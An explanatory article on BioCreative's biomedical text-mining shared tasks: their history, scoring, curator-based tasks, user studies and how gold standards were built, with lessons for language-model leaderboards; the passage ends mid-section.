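# BioCreative's shared tasks in biomedical text mining and their lessons for language-model leaderboards

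## What a shared task is and how BioCreative began

BioCreative, short for Critical Assessment of Information Extraction in Biology, is a series of evaluations of text-mining programs, which extract structured facts from prose. Research teams run their programs on the same biomedical texts, which they have not seen before, and the organisers score the output against answers prepared by human experts. A typical task is to identify the genes a paper mentions. The series grew out of several years of discussion between Alfonso Valencia, who led a protein research group in Madrid, and Lynette Hirschman of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the United States. They ran the first edition in 2003 and 2004 with their colleagues Christian Blaschke and Alexander Yeh. The ninth took place in 2025.

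In a shared task, many teams attempt one defined task on the same data, and the organisers score all of them in the same way. An edition of BioCreative usually has several tasks, which the organisers now call tracks. A team's complete set of answers for a track is called a run, and the experts' answers are called the gold standard. Public language-model leaderboards, which rank chatbots and similar systems by score, work on the same principle, and anyone who runs one has to settle most of the questions that BioCreative's organisers have faced since 2003.

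### Private data and incomparable scores

Blaschke, Hirschman and colleagues (2003) explained why they started BioCreative in *Critical Assessment of Information Extraction Systems in Biology*. More and more groups were mining the biological literature, but they worked on different problems, often with private datasets, and had no common way of scoring. Nobody could tell how well the existing systems performed or how they would do in a real application. The founders compared this to news-text processing in the late 1980s, before that field had common evaluations.

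When groups tested their programs on private data, readers could not reliably compare the scores. Suppose two groups each publish a score of 80% for finding gene names. One group's texts may be easier, or its experts may accept "Cacna1f" where the other group's experts insist on "Cacna1f gene". One group may count every mention of a gene and the other count each gene once. Any of these differences could hide a large gap between the programs or create one where none exists, and a reader who has neither dataset cannot check. Krallinger, Morgan and colleagues (2008) remarked in *Evaluation of text-mining systems for biology* that without a benchmark on common data, users can hardly decide which application suits a given problem.

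A common test makes scores comparable almost by construction, but how well those scores predict performance in real use depends on how closely the test resembles that use. BioCreative's founders tried to make their tests realistic by taking the tasks from biocuration, the work of experts who read papers and enter the findings in biological databases.

### What the organisers borrowed

The method came from the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), seven meetings held over about ten years from 1987. Teams competed to extract events from news reports. Arighi, Lu and colleagues (2011), in *Overview of the BioCreative III Workshop*, credit MUC with combining answers from human judges, a common output format and a common set of measures, a combination that later series copied.

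The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which has met every year since 1992, applied that method to searching large text collections. It contributed the format of a yearly conference made up of separate tracks. Its Genomics track started in 2003, the same year as BioCreative. TREC still uses the track format, and its call for 2027 asked for proposals for new tracks and required every existing track to reapply to continue.

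BioCreative's precedent in biology was CASP, the Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein Structure Prediction, which has run every two years since 1994. Entrants predict a protein's shape from its sequence, and assessors compare the predictions with structures solved by experiment. Blaschke and colleagues described their plan as "CASP-like" and adopted CASP's stated view that comparing methods and judging the field's progress matter more than winning.

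The closest precedent was the 2002 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest. Its organisers gave contestants papers about the fruit fly and lists of the genes in them, and asked which papers deserved an entry in FlyBase, the fruit-fly database, and which genes had experimental evidence to support them. Yeh and Hirschman had published an analysis of that contest before BioCreative began. They had learned from it that curators' existing records could serve as a gold standard. This saved work, because a database's staff had already done much of the expert reading for their own purposes.

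It is unclear how far the CASP attitude survived. Organisers publish scores, and teams notice their rankings. For instance, *I-NOWJ*, a paper from the ninth edition, reports that the team's official submission ranked first in both subtasks of its track.

### One edition from call to publication

The gene mention task of BioCreative II, in 2006, is a good example because it was simple. Teams had to mark every gene and protein name in sentences from biomedical abstracts.

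The organisers first defined the task and issued a call for participants. They then released training data, sentences in which biologists had marked the names, and gave teams a development period to build and tune their programs. According to *Overview of BioCreative II gene mention recognition*, most of the data came from the training and test sets of the first edition, which the organisers no longer needed to keep secret.

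The organisers then released a blind test set, meaning that participants could not see the answers before the deadline. It contained 5,000 sentences held in reserve since the first edition. Teams had only a short time to answer, to keep them from doing the work by hand. Each of the 21 teams could submit up to three runs.

After the deadline, the organisers scored the runs by criteria they had fixed in advance and sent the results to the teams. The teams could compare their systems at a workshop in April 2007. An overview of the whole edition, overviews of each task, and descriptions of individual systems came out together in September 2008. Readers need these papers to understand why one approach beat another, because the score table does not explain it.

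Schedules have since become much shorter. For ToxHabits, a 2025 track on mentions of smoking, alcohol and drug use in Spanish clinical texts, the NLP for Biomedical Information Analysis group in Barcelona released training data on 30 April and the test set on 26 May. Answers were due on 9 June, results on 10 June and papers on 23 June, so the cycle took under eight weeks. Even so, the deadline for answers was four weeks later than the one in the general call for that edition.

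Arighi, Wu and colleagues (2014) point out in *BioCreative-IV virtual issue* that only the shared tasks proper involve releasing training and test data. Since 2010 BioCreative has also had an interactive track, in which curators try out the programs.

### Precision, recall and F-measure

Most BioCreative scores are based on three numbers. Suppose a text mentions 10 different genes and a program lists 8, of which 6 are right.

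Precision is the share of returned answers that are right: 6/8 = 0.75. Recall is the share of right answers that the program returned: 6/10 = 0.60. The two pull against each other, since a cautious program that returns only what it is sure of will tend to gain precision and lose recall. The F-measure, also written F-score or F1, combines them as their harmonic mean:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 = 0.67

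Doubling the number of right answers and dividing by the combined length of both lists gives the same number, 12/18. The calculation doesn't include the genes that the program correctly left out, which is convenient because a database may hold tens of thousands of them.

An ordinary average of precision and recall would overrate programs that score high on one and low on the other. A program that correctly returns one gene out of ten, and nothing else, has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.10. The average of the two is 0.55, even though the program missed nine genes. Its F-measure is 0.18.

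With this measure, the first edition could show the size of the problem the founders had complained about. *Overview of BioCreAtIvE* (Hirschman, Yeh and colleagues, 2005) reported results for gene normalization, the task of listing the database identifiers of the genes that a text mentions. The best F-measures were 0.92 for yeast, 0.82 for fly and 0.79 for mouse. Yeast genes have regular names, while fly genes often share theirs with ordinary English words, and the mouse training data omitted nearly half of the genes they should have listed. A group that had tested privately on yeast could therefore have looked thirteen points better than an equally good group that had tested on mouse.

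Scores in the first edition also depended heavily on the task. Four of the 15 teams that tried to find gene names in sentences scored above 0.80, while programs that looked for organisation names in news text had already scored above 0.90. A much harder task was to find the passage in a full paper that supports a given statement about a protein's function, and systems were only about 30% accurate. Performance fell by roughly half when the systems also had to work out the statement themselves.

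Because every team answers the same questions, organisers can also pool the answers. In the 2006 gene mention task, the best single system reached an F-measure of 0.872, while a weighted combination of all 21 systems reached 0.905. Krallinger and colleagues note that even the weak systems helped.

### The editions so far

The tasks in the table come mainly from the list of tracks on BioCreative's website, and the years are those of the workshops. The list doesn't include how many teams took part, so the last column gives totals from overview papers for four editions. For the others, it gives the count for a single track or a dash.

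| Edition | Year | Main tasks | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2004 | Gene names in sentences; gene normalization for fly, mouse and yeast; functions of human proteins | 27 |
| II | 2007 | Gene names; human gene normalization; protein–protein interactions | 44 |
| II.5 | 2009 | Protein–protein interactions in full papers | – |
| III | 2010 | Gene normalization in full papers, for any species; protein–protein interactions; trial of interactive tools | 23 |
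| IV | 2013 | Common file format; chemical and drug names; web services for a toxicology database; gene functions; interactive tools | 44 |
| V | 2015 | Chemical–disease relations; chemical names in patents; causal statements; interactive tools | – |
| VI | 2017 | Database identifiers for papers; interactions and mutations for precision medicine; chemical–protein interactions | – |
| VII | 2021 | Drug–protein relations; chemicals in full papers; medication names in tweets; COVID-19 literature | 30 in the drug–protein track |
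| VIII | 2023 | Relations between biomedical entities; symptoms in Spanish clinical text; findings from children's physical examinations | – |
| IX | 2025 | Multi-step medical questions; substance use in Spanish clinical text | 13 in the question-answering track |

The first workshop took place in Granada from 28 to 31 March 2004, with groups from ten countries, and the ninth in Montreal in August 2025. The table does not include a 2012 workshop, which was mostly about how curators work, or an intermediate round called V.5, on chemical and gene names in patents.

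The team numbers count only teams that finished, and many do not. In the chemical-names track of the fourth edition, 65 groups registered and 27 sent in results. A single popular track can also account for most of an edition's teams. The drug–protein track in 2021 had 30 teams, which *Overview of DrugProt task at BioCreative VII* reports as the highest turnout for any BioCreative task until then. BioCreative's call for the ninth edition also listed a third track, on splitting clinical notes into sentences, but the *Proceedings of the BioCreative IX Challenge and Workshop (BC9)* (2025) contain no papers from it.

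By 2025 the competing systems were largely built on language models. The question-answering track, MedHopQA, had 1,000 questions, each requiring facts from two linked Wikipedia pages. The *Overview of the MedHopQA track at BioCreative IX* (2025) reports that the best run gave exactly the expected short answer 87.30% of the time, compared with 60.20% for a language model on its own.

No call for a tenth BioCreative had appeared by early December 2026. The last three editions came two years apart, and registration for the ninth opened only in March of the year it was held, so a workshop in 2027 would still fit the pattern. In September 2026 the US National Library of Medicine, where two of the ninth edition's organisers work, launched a separate set of prize competitions, worth $500,000, on AI search of biomedical literature and data. Shared tasks remain popular. BioASQ, a similar series on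 biomedical question answering, drew 87 teams to its fourteenth edition, according to the *Overview of BioASQ 2026* (2026), and one task alone received 821 submissions.

### How a language-model leaderboard differs in form

After a BioCreative track's deadline, the organisers can release the answers and use the old test as training data for the next edition, as happened in 2006. A leaderboard stays open, and its operator adds new models as companies release them. The operator must either keep the answers secret indefinitely or accept that later models may have trained on them. Models in the same table may also have been tested a year apart. MedHopQA falls between the two forms. Its organisers took 48 official submissions from 13 teams, accepted 19 more in an unofficial round, and put the materials on Codabench, a web platform for such contests.

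In the classic shared task, each team runs its own program and sends the organisers a file of answers. A leaderboard's operator often queries the model directly, and so chooses the wording of the question and the settings, which a BioCreative team would choose for itself. Shared tasks have been moving towards direct access for some time. In 2013, 12 teams in one BioCreative track put their programs online as 44 web services, to which a toxicology database could send text. *Overview of the ClinIQLink 2025 Shared Task on Medical Question-Answering* (Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2025) describes a stricter arrangement, in which teams hand over their systems in packaged form and the organisers run them, so the questions stay on machines the teams do not control. An operator who queries a commercial model through its maker's service sends the questions to the maker with every test.

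Leaderboards also rank products. Companies have entered BioCreative too (NVIDIA and Saama Technologies were among the 30 drug–protein teams), but they chose to enter, and did so as research teams. A leaderboard can include a company's model without the company applying, and the company's sales may depend on the model's rank. Krallinger and colleagues list seven purposes of a community evaluation, including comparing methods, building gold standards and encouraging collaboration, but not picking a winner. Leaderboards usually emphasize the ranking, and a company that ranks high doesn't have to explain how it did so.

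## Choosing a task that matters to its users

A ranking helps only people who need the ranked task done, so an organiser has to choose the task first. BioCreative took its tasks from curators' daily work, but systems that scored well on a simplified part of that work often did badly on tasks closer to the whole job.

### The curator's job as a source of tasks

According to Hirschman and colleagues, a curator of a gene database first finds papers that report experimental results about one organism's genes. She then lists the genes for which a paper contains enough information to record, using the database's own identifiers. Finally, she records what each gene's product does, using terms from the Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for the functions of gene products, the processes they take part in and their place in the cell. By 2005, about 30 databases and organisations were using that vocabulary.

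BioCreative's first edition set tasks in listing genes and recording their functions. It left out searching for papers, which the 2002 KDD Cup had already covered. The second edition turned the work of building protein interaction databases into tasks. Teams identified relevant abstracts, listed the pairs of proteins that a paper showed to interact, identified the experimental method, and quoted the passage that best supported each interaction.

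The organisers based the tasks on steps in the curators' work, so somebody already wanted the output. This also gave the organisers experts to consult and existing records to score against. An organiser who starts from a convenient dataset may have neither the experts nor the records.

### Building blocks and whole jobs

The organisers still had to decide how much of the job to ask for at once. Hirschman and colleagues call marking gene names in sentences a "building block" task. No database needs sentences with the gene names marked, but a program has to find the names before it can do anything more useful with them. Teams could enter without knowing much biology. Fifteen entered, the most for any task in that edition, while only eight tried the gene lists.

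A small task also makes errors easier to trace. Programs scored lower on gene names than on organisation names in news text. The organisers attributed about half of this gap to length, because gene names tend to be longer and programs do worse on long names.

The gene-function task was much closer to a curator's real work. Teams received about 1,000 items, each with a full paper, a protein and a Gene Ontology term, and had to return the passage that justified linking the term to the protein. The organisers supplied about 800 training papers with the curators' conclusions but without the supporting passages, because they had decided to provide the data as a database would hold it.

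This was hard because the evidence a curator wanted could be in a sentence that didn't name the protein. For example, one paper states that calmodulin binds to all the RGS proteins tested, including RGS16. A later sentence discusses how RGS proteins regulate a signalling pathway but doesn't name RGS16. The curator wants the later sentence, but a program can use it only if it has connected it to the earlier one.

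Several systems found a correct passage for just over 300 of the 1,000 items, which is where the figure of about 30% comes from. Others answered only when the evidence was very strong, and got a higher proportion right on far fewer items. Hirschman and colleagues explain the 30% with simple arithmetic. A program must identify the protein, identify the term and link the two correctly. If it manages each step 70% of the time, it succeeds on about a third of the items:

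0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34

The calculation is rough because it assumes that the steps fail independently and because the organisers did not measure each step. It still shows that a component can look respectable on its own yet be part of a system that fails its user two times out of three.

### From abstracts to full papers

The gene lists had looked more promising after the first edition, when Hirschman and colleagues thought the tools that produced them might be ready for use in curation, at least for organisms with regular gene names, such as yeast. But teams had worked only from abstracts, and the organisers had told them which organism each abstract was about. A curator reads the whole paper and has to work out the organism. Later editions removed these simplifications.

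| Edition | What systems had to list | Text | Best F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Yeast genes | Abstracts | 0.92 |
| I | Fly genes | Abstracts | 0.82 |
| I | Mouse genes | Abstracts | 0.79 |
| II | Human genes | Abstracts | 0.81 |
| II | Interacting proteins, any species | Full papers | 0.52 |
| II | Pairs of interacting proteins | Full papers | 0.29 |
| III | Genes, any species | Full papers | 0.41 (break-even) |

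(Anyone checking these figures should know that Krallinger and colleagues print the fly and mouse scores the wrong way round.)

The score of 0.29 for interacting pairs follows the same arithmetic as the gene-function task. A pair is right only if both proteins are right, and 0.52 × 0.52 is 0.27. Krallinger and colleagues remark that the result was, if anything, slightly better than they expected. Curators also accepted only interactions for which the paper itself described an experiment.

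The break-even point in the last row is the score where precision and recall are equal in a ranked list, so it is comparable with an F-measure. In *The gene normalization task in BioCreative III*, Lu, Kao and colleagues (2011) attributed the fall to the length of the papers and missing species information. More than 70% of the papers mentioned more than one species, and mentioning five or more was not unusual. The text around a gene's name often did not mention the species.

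Part of the fall, though, came from how the organisers chose papers for expert annotation. They could get expert answers for only 50 of the 507 test papers, and they deliberately picked the 50 on which the teams' systems disagreed most, which were harder than the rest. Against a silver standard, meaning answers inferred from the submitted runs, the best break-even point over all 507 papers was 0.50, the figure Arighi and colleagues quote in their overview of the edition. Even this higher figure is well below the 0.79 to 0.92 of the earlier editions.

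Selecting relevant abstracts also got harder as the task became more realistic. In the second edition, half of the test abstracts were relevant, and the best F-measure was 0.78. In the third, the 6,000 abstracts came from many more journals, only 15% were relevant, and the best F-measure was 0.61. Arighi and colleagues believe the technology improved over these years but cannot say by how much, because the test changed each time.

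A system with a low score can still be useful, so whether 0.61 is good enough depends on the job. The best abstract-selection systems missed at least 43% of the relevant abstracts, too many for them to run unattended. But about 70% of the abstracts in the top 7% of the best ranked list were relevant, compared with 15% of the whole set. A curator without time to read every paper would gain a lot by reading that list from the top.

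### A database sets its own task

In 2012 the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database, which records how chemicals affect genes and diseases, ran a BioCreative track based on its own curation backlog. *Collaborative biocuration* (2012) describes the track, in which seven groups had to rank 444 papers by how useful they were to a curator, find the genes, chemicals and diseases in each abstract, and build a web page where a curator could use the output.

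The systems ranked papers well, scoring between 71% and 80% on mean average precision, a measure that rewards putting relevant papers near the top. Finding the chemicals, diseases and genes that curators had recorded was harder. One group found 82% of the chemicals, the highest share. A different group did best on the other two, with 65% of the diseases and 49% of the genes. Four of the seven groups scored close to zero on diseases. No system could have found all the genes, because curators sometimes took genes from the full paper and the systems saw only the abstract.

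The database's staff then ran their existing software on the same test. It beat all seven groups in nearly every category, including the ranking. Its makers had an advantage, since they knew the database's rules and had been adjusting their tools to them for years. Still, this comparison mattered most to the database. The staff kept their software largely as it was, planned to work with one group on disease names, and took some ideas from the web pages. A table of only the seven entrants would have shown which one won, but not that the database already had better software. Language-model leaderboards seldom include the tool a prospective user would be replacing.

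### Curators try the tools

BioCreative's organisers started the interactive track in 2010 because scores against a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a tool saves anyone time. According to *BioCreative III interactive task*, earlier editions had not looked at whether curators would adopt a tool or how it would fit into their work.

The organisers set up a User Advisory Group of 13 people from gene and protein databases and from industry. It met every month for nine months, helped to define the task and tested the six systems that entered. Its members told the organisers that a curator usually stops reading a list of suggestions after about five wrong ones, a limit that no score had captured. They also had trouble agreeing on which genes in a paper are important enough to record. They settled on a definition for the track, but their discussions showed that each database has its own,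 so a task that suits one group of curators may not quite suit another.

The 2010 trial was small, with at least two curators inspecting each system and only four papers, chosen because they were awkward. When asked for papers on the human gene WASP, several systems also returned papers on a different gene, N-WASP, and some confused the gene with the insect.

*An overview of the BioCreative 2012 Workshop Track III* (Arighi, Carterette and colleagues, 2013) reports on six systems, each tested on its own curation task and its own documents, usually 50 abstracts. Curators processed half of the documents by hand and half with the tool, and recorded their time. Experts prepared a gold standard for checking accuracy, and the curators filled in a survey on a scale from 1 to 7. About 40 curators took part in some way, but only two to four produced the results for any one system.

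Each figure in the table is the time one curator needed by hand divided by their time with the tool, so a figure above 1 means the curator was faster with the tool.

| System | What the curators recorded | Time by hand ÷ time with tool | Would recommend (median, 1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textpresso | Where proteins sit in the cell | 2.3, 2.5 | 3.5 |
| eFIP | Interactions of phosphorylated proteins | 2.4, 2.5 | 5 |
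| PubTator | Genes in abstracts | 1.8, 1.7 | 7 |
| T-HOD | Links between genes and diseases | 0.9, 1.3, 1.2, 4.0 | 3 |
| Phenoscape | Physical traits of fish and other vertebrates | 1.0, 0.8 | 3 |
| PPInterFinder | Interactions of human proteins | 0.9 | 2 |

Speed and accuracy did not always improve together. PubTator saved time without reducing accuracy. One curator's F-measure rose from 0.92 to 0.98 and the other's from 0.82 to 0.83. Phenoscape saved no time but made two of its three curators more accurate. Curators were less accurate with PPInterFinder than without it. The curator who worked four times faster with T-HOD checked only the tool's suggestions and did not look for anything it missed.

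PubTator was more useful than one would have predicted from its own scores. Alone, it reached an F-measure of 0.82 on the first curator's documents, far below what she achieved by hand. But she was faster and more accurate with its help, because correcting a mostly right list is quicker than making one from scratch.

These numbers are too small to rank the six tools, and Arighi and colleagues warn against comparing accuracy across tasks this different. They also note that the manual half of the study may not match how curators normally work, so the time saved in practice could differ. They were more confident in the findings from 38 survey forms, including some from a demonstration session at the workshop. Curators' overall opinion of a system depended closely on how well it helped them finish the task. Most systems got good marks for design and ease of use, including ones that the curators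 would not recommend.

Later editions expanded the format. Wang, Abdul and colleagues report in *Overview of the interactive task in BioCreative V* that 43 curators tested seven systems in 2015. Curators could commit to about 12 hours, including timed work both by hand and with the tool, or to an hour or less of set exercises on the tool's website.

One of the 2015 studies shows how easily a comparison of this kind can mislead. Dai, Su and colleagues (2016), in *MET network in PubMed*, recruited 17 curators, six of whom took part, to record how genes and cancers relate in abstracts about the spread of tumours. The curators managed 8.4 abstracts an hour with the tool and 9.5 by hand, so the tool seemed to slow them down. But some of them already knew the program used for the manual half. Many also marked the genes by hand without looking up their identifiers, while the tool showed every identifier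 for them to check. After the developers redesigned the tool so that curators marked the supporting sentence first, the rate rose to 12.3 an hour. By then the curators had practised for two weeks, and nobody repeated the manual half, so the study can't separate the effect of the redesign from that of practice.

Other studies have similar problems. In *tagtog*, from the 2013 edition, an expert on maize genes took 6 hours 34 minutes to annotate 20 papers by hand and 4 hours 5 minutes to correct the tool's output on 20 others. Using the tool took more than a third less time, but the comparison involved only one person and two different sets of papers. The curators in *LiverCancerMarkerRIF* agreed that the tool helped them, yet in some cases they took longer with it than without it, so users' opinions are worth collecting but can't replace timing the work.

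Time savings outside BioCreative vary just as widely, so an organiser cannot rely on a figure from someone else's task. *Text-mining-assisted biocuration workflows in Argo* (Rak, Batista-Navarro and colleagues, 2014) cites one earlier study in which a gene-finding program cut the time to curate fruit-fly records by 20%, and another in which Textpresso made curating worm proteins eight times as efficient.

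### Do language-model benchmarks measure what they claim?

Few language-model benchmarks come with a study of users, and many are presented with broader claims than BioCreative's tasks were. A benchmark may consist of exam questions while its name or publicity refers to reasoning or medical skill. Whether the questions support the claim is a question of construct validity, the psychologists' term for how well a test represents what it is supposed to measure.

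*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. The reviewers found weaknesses in how benchmarks defined the ability they were meant to measure, chose tasks and scored answers. About half of the benchmarks set out to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without defining it clearly, and only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. One of the paper's examples is a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score is a poor guide to how it handles awkward numbers.

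Medical evaluations of language models often use material that differs from what users work with, as BioCreative found with abstracts and full papers. *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu, Orr-Ewing and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 519 studies published between 2022 and early 2024. Only 5% used real patient care data. The most common task, in nearly 45% of the studies, was testing medical knowledge, for example with licensing-exam questions. Models are now several generations newer, but that does not make exam questions more representative of clinical work.

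Wei, Sun, Papay and colleagues (2025) make a serious case for narrow tests with *BrowseComp*, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but short and easy to check. They concede that real users ask vaguer questions and often want long answers. They compare the test to programming contests, which leave out most of a programmer's job but are still a useful test of coding ability. Easy checking also lets anyone repeat the test with little effort and get the same score, which is difficult when the result depends on the habits of a few curators.

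BioCreative's 2010 gene-listing task helped to produce a useful tool, even though its scores were a poor guide to how useful that tool would be. The top break-even score was only 0.41. Two of the best teams released their programs as GenNorm and GeneTUKit, and PubTator's developers built both into their tool. Two years after the task, PubTator was the tool that curators most wanted to recommend.

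The defence therefore works better for some uses of a benchmark than for others. A developer who wants to know which of two methods finds more genes can rely on a building-block task, but a hospital or a database choosing a product needs evidence about its own work. An operator who publishes a narrow score for such readers should at least describe the task plainly, for instance as "answers short questions about medicine" rather than "medical ability".

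A leaderboard operator could also test directly whether the ranking holds for users doing real work. BioCreative struggled to find enough curators for six or seven systems, so timing users on every new model would be impractical, but the operator could test a few models from the top, middle and bottom of the table.

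## Building the gold standard

BioCreative's organisers have obtained the correct answers for their tasks in four ways: by adapting existing database records, by having experts annotate texts from scratch, by asking experts to judge the answers that teams submitted, and by inferring answers from the submissions alone. All four methods left errors, and later checks were needed to find out how many.

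### Adapting a database's records

For the gene lists in the first edition, the organisers started from existing records in the yeast, fly and mouse databases. The main obstacle, according to Colosimo, Morgan and colleagues (2005) in *Data preparation and interannotator agreement*, was that fly and mouse curators work from full papers, while the teams had only abstracts, which mentioned just 25% of the recorded fly genes and 36% of the mouse genes. The organisers therefore compiled the known names of every gene, which took about a week per organism, and wrote a program that searched each abstract for them. If the program found none of a gene's names, it removed the gene from the list.

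This produced 5,000 training abstracts per organism with hardly any work on each, but the data were noisy, meaning that some examples had partly wrong answers. The program deleted genes by mistake when an abstract used a variant of the listed name, such as "polgamma B" for "polgamma 2". It also could not add a gene that the database had never recorded. The mouse database left out genes that a paper mentioned only in passing, whereas the task's rules counted every mouse gene in the abstract.

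The organisers measured the noise in the program's lists by running it on the test abstracts and comparing the output with answers that annotators had corrected by hand. *Overview of BioCreAtIvE task 1B* (Hirschman, Colosimo and colleagues, 2005) reports the quality of the lists alongside the teams' scores.

| Organism | Precision of training lists | Recall of training lists | F-measure of training lists | Best system's F-measure |
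|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Fly | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Mouse | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.79 |

(The published figures for fly do not fit together, since a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.86 would give 0.89.)

On yeast and fly, the best systems scored about as well as the data they had trained on, so noise in that data may have limited them. But on mouse, the median system scored 0.74, higher than its training lists, so noisy examples do not strictly limit how well a system can score.

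Errors in the test answers are more serious because they change the scores directly. An annotator therefore edited the test abstracts by hand, at 250 a week, and the organisers spent another week assembling and verifying the data. For mouse, 205 of the 495 genes in the finished answers were ones the database had not listed for those papers. The figure was 75 of 615 for yeast and 32 of 431 for fly. Existing records save much more work when the database and the task have similar rules about what to record.

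### Annotating from scratch

The gene mention task needed new annotation because the databases did not record where in a sentence a gene's name begins and ends. In *GENETAG*, Tanabe, Xie and colleagues (2005) describe annotating 20,000 sentences. A program tagged the gene names first, and three experts in biochemistry, genetics and molecular biology corrected its tags.

Accounts differ on what rules the annotators followed. Hirschman and colleagues wrote that these biologists had no explicit guidelines, while Tanabe and colleagues wrote that guidelines existed but did not cover some cases the annotators soon met. For example, it seems harsh to require a program to return the whole phrase "src homology 2 and 3", but "3" alone is not a gene name. The annotators sometimes had to consult books, websites or the full paper to decide, and with 20,000 sentences to finish, they gave up some consistency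 for speed. Nobody systematically studied how well they agreed.

*Overview of BioCreative II gene mention recognition* reports that, before the second edition, the organisers searched the data for strings marked as a gene in one sentence but not in another. They found about 1,500 such strings, which occurred some 13,500 times, and annotators reviewed every occurrence. By the end, the main gene annotations had changed in 13.9% of the sentences. Not all of these changes corrected errors, because the organisers had also switched from marking whole words to marking individual characters, which by itself gave some names new boundaries. Even so, the changes were extensive enough to make scores from the two editions hard to compare. A search like this takes little effort and would work on any dataset in which the same item appears more than once.

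Better guidelines also help annotators agree. *Protein Name Tagging Guidelines* (2005) reports that three coders marked protein names much more consistently after a revision of the guidelines, with an average F-measure of 0.868 between pairs of coders. Names that run across a list, such as "CSN subunits 4, 5, 6", remained difficult, with an average of 0.718.

The eighth edition had a much stricter procedure. In *The biomedical relationship corpus of the BioRED track at the BioCreative VIII*, Islamaj, Wei and colleagues describe how eight experts at the National Library of Medicine annotated 400 new abstracts with genes, diseases, chemicals and the relations between them. Two experts annotated each abstract separately, then reviewed each other's annotations without knowing whose they were. In a third round, they learned who their partner was and discussed the abstract until they agreed on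 everything. The final annotations contain 15,400 marked names and 6,034 relations.

However, the experts were correcting names and relations that software had already marked. This saves time, as curators found when they tried PubTator in 2012, but a tired annotator may leave a plausible mistake uncorrected. A competing system that works like the software would then have a small advantage, and the organisers' own baseline used tools from the same family.

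### Judging what the teams send in

For the gene-function task in the first BioCreative, teams had to quote the passage that supported a statement about a protein. No list of acceptable passages existed, so the European Bioinformatics Institute, which maintains a database of protein functions, lent three of its curators to judge the submissions. *An evaluation of GO annotation retrieval for BioCreAtIvE and GOA* (Camon, Barrell and colleagues, 2005) describes the effort this took.

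The curators first spent a month annotating about 200 test papers. The teams then submitted 30,000 results, of which the curators had time to evaluate 22,000 in two months, roughly 500 every working day. They skipped whole proteins so that the missing evaluations affected every team in the same way. For each passage, they decided separately whether it supported the function and whether it concerned the right protein. Most passages were too long, which slowed the work considerably. A single curator judged the harder half of the task, in which systems had to work out the function themselves.

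Judging answers after teams submit them lets experts accept good ones that nobody had anticipated. The judgements also gave later teams the training passages that the first teams had lacked. But the work of judging grows with every run, and a team that tries the test a year later will return passages that no curator has seen. An organiser would therefore need judges available for as long as a leaderboard stays open.

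### How often experts agree

Inter-annotator agreement is how often two experts, working separately, give the same answer. Organisers need this figure to judge how far they can trust the gold standard. It also gives a rough idea of the best score a system could reasonably get.

In the first edition, three annotators each listed the genes in the same 89 abstracts, about 30 per organism. In the second, two annotators listed the human genes in 30 abstracts, agreeing on 71 identifiers and differing on 7, according to *Overview of BioCreative II gene normalization* (Morgan, Lu and colleagues, 2008). The Gene Ontology curators re-annotated 30 papers that a colleague had already annotated. For the third edition, curators from two protein interaction databases, BioGRID and MINT, decided whether abstracts were relevant to their work, and 200 abstracts went to both groups. *Benchmarking of the 2010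 BioCreative Challenge III text-mining competition* (Chatr-aryamontri, Winter and colleagues, 2011) compares their decisions.

| What the experts recorded | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Yeast genes in abstracts | 91% | Colosimo and colleagues |
| Fly genes in abstracts | 87% | Colosimo and colleagues |
| Mouse genes in abstracts | 69% | Colosimo and colleagues |
| Human genes in abstracts | 91% | Morgan and colleagues |
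| Protein functions in full papers | 39% (exact term) | Camon and colleagues |
| Relevance of an abstract to protein interactions | 95% | Chatr-aryamontri and colleagues |

These percentages are not directly comparable. In the yeast, fly and mouse study, a gene counted as a disagreement if any one of the three annotators differed, which is stricter than comparing two people. Some of the 95% agreement could be due to chance, because the question had only two possible answers. About 15% of the abstracts in that track's full test set were relevant. If the shared abstracts had a similar mix, two people who each labeled 15% of them "relevant" at random would agree on about 75% of them (0.85² + 0.15²).

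The reasons for disagreement matter as much as the rate. The most common mistake in the gene lists was overlooking a gene, followed by listing a gene from another species. Careful checking can fix both. Species mistakes happened most with mouse abstracts, because these often discuss a human gene of the same name.

For protein functions, the curators chose terms from the Gene Ontology, which arranges them from general to specific. In 19% of cases the second curator chose a broader or narrower version of the first curator's term, and in 43% a term from another branch. When the three curators reviewed the results together, they judged 94% of the chosen terms correct, but individually they had found 72% of the valid terms. So most of the disagreement came from curators picking different correct answers out of a long list, depending on their background and confidence. A program scored by exact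 match against one curator's list would lose points for answers that another curator would have given.

### Using the submissions to find mistakes

A second annotator for every abstract in the first edition would have cost too much, so Colosimo and colleagues used the teams' submissions to check the answer key. They looked at every gene that more than 75% of the submissions had returned but the key lacked, and at every gene in the key that all the submissions had missed. For mouse, the key was wrong about 52 of the 70 genes in the first group and nine of the 43 in the second.

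The check took one annotator a week for all three organisms. It changed about 1% of the answers for yeast and fly and 8% for mouse. As a result, three of the 15 mouse submissions changed rank by F-measure, and a different submission took third place. The check missed some errors that the three annotators had already caught by comparing notes.

Morgan and colleagues did the same in the second edition, with a lower threshold. They re-examined 219 annotations on which more than half of the teams disagreed with the key, then added 32 genes and removed 21, leaving about three-quarters of the disputed annotations unchanged. Even all 20 teams could be wrong, as when they listed the human gene Notch1 for an abstract about experiments on mice. The organisers therefore needed an expert to check each disputed case, and the method cannot reveal errors that the systems and the key share.

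### Inferring answers from the submissions

In the third edition, Lu and colleagues used the submissions both to choose the 50 papers for expert annotation and to infer answers for all 507.

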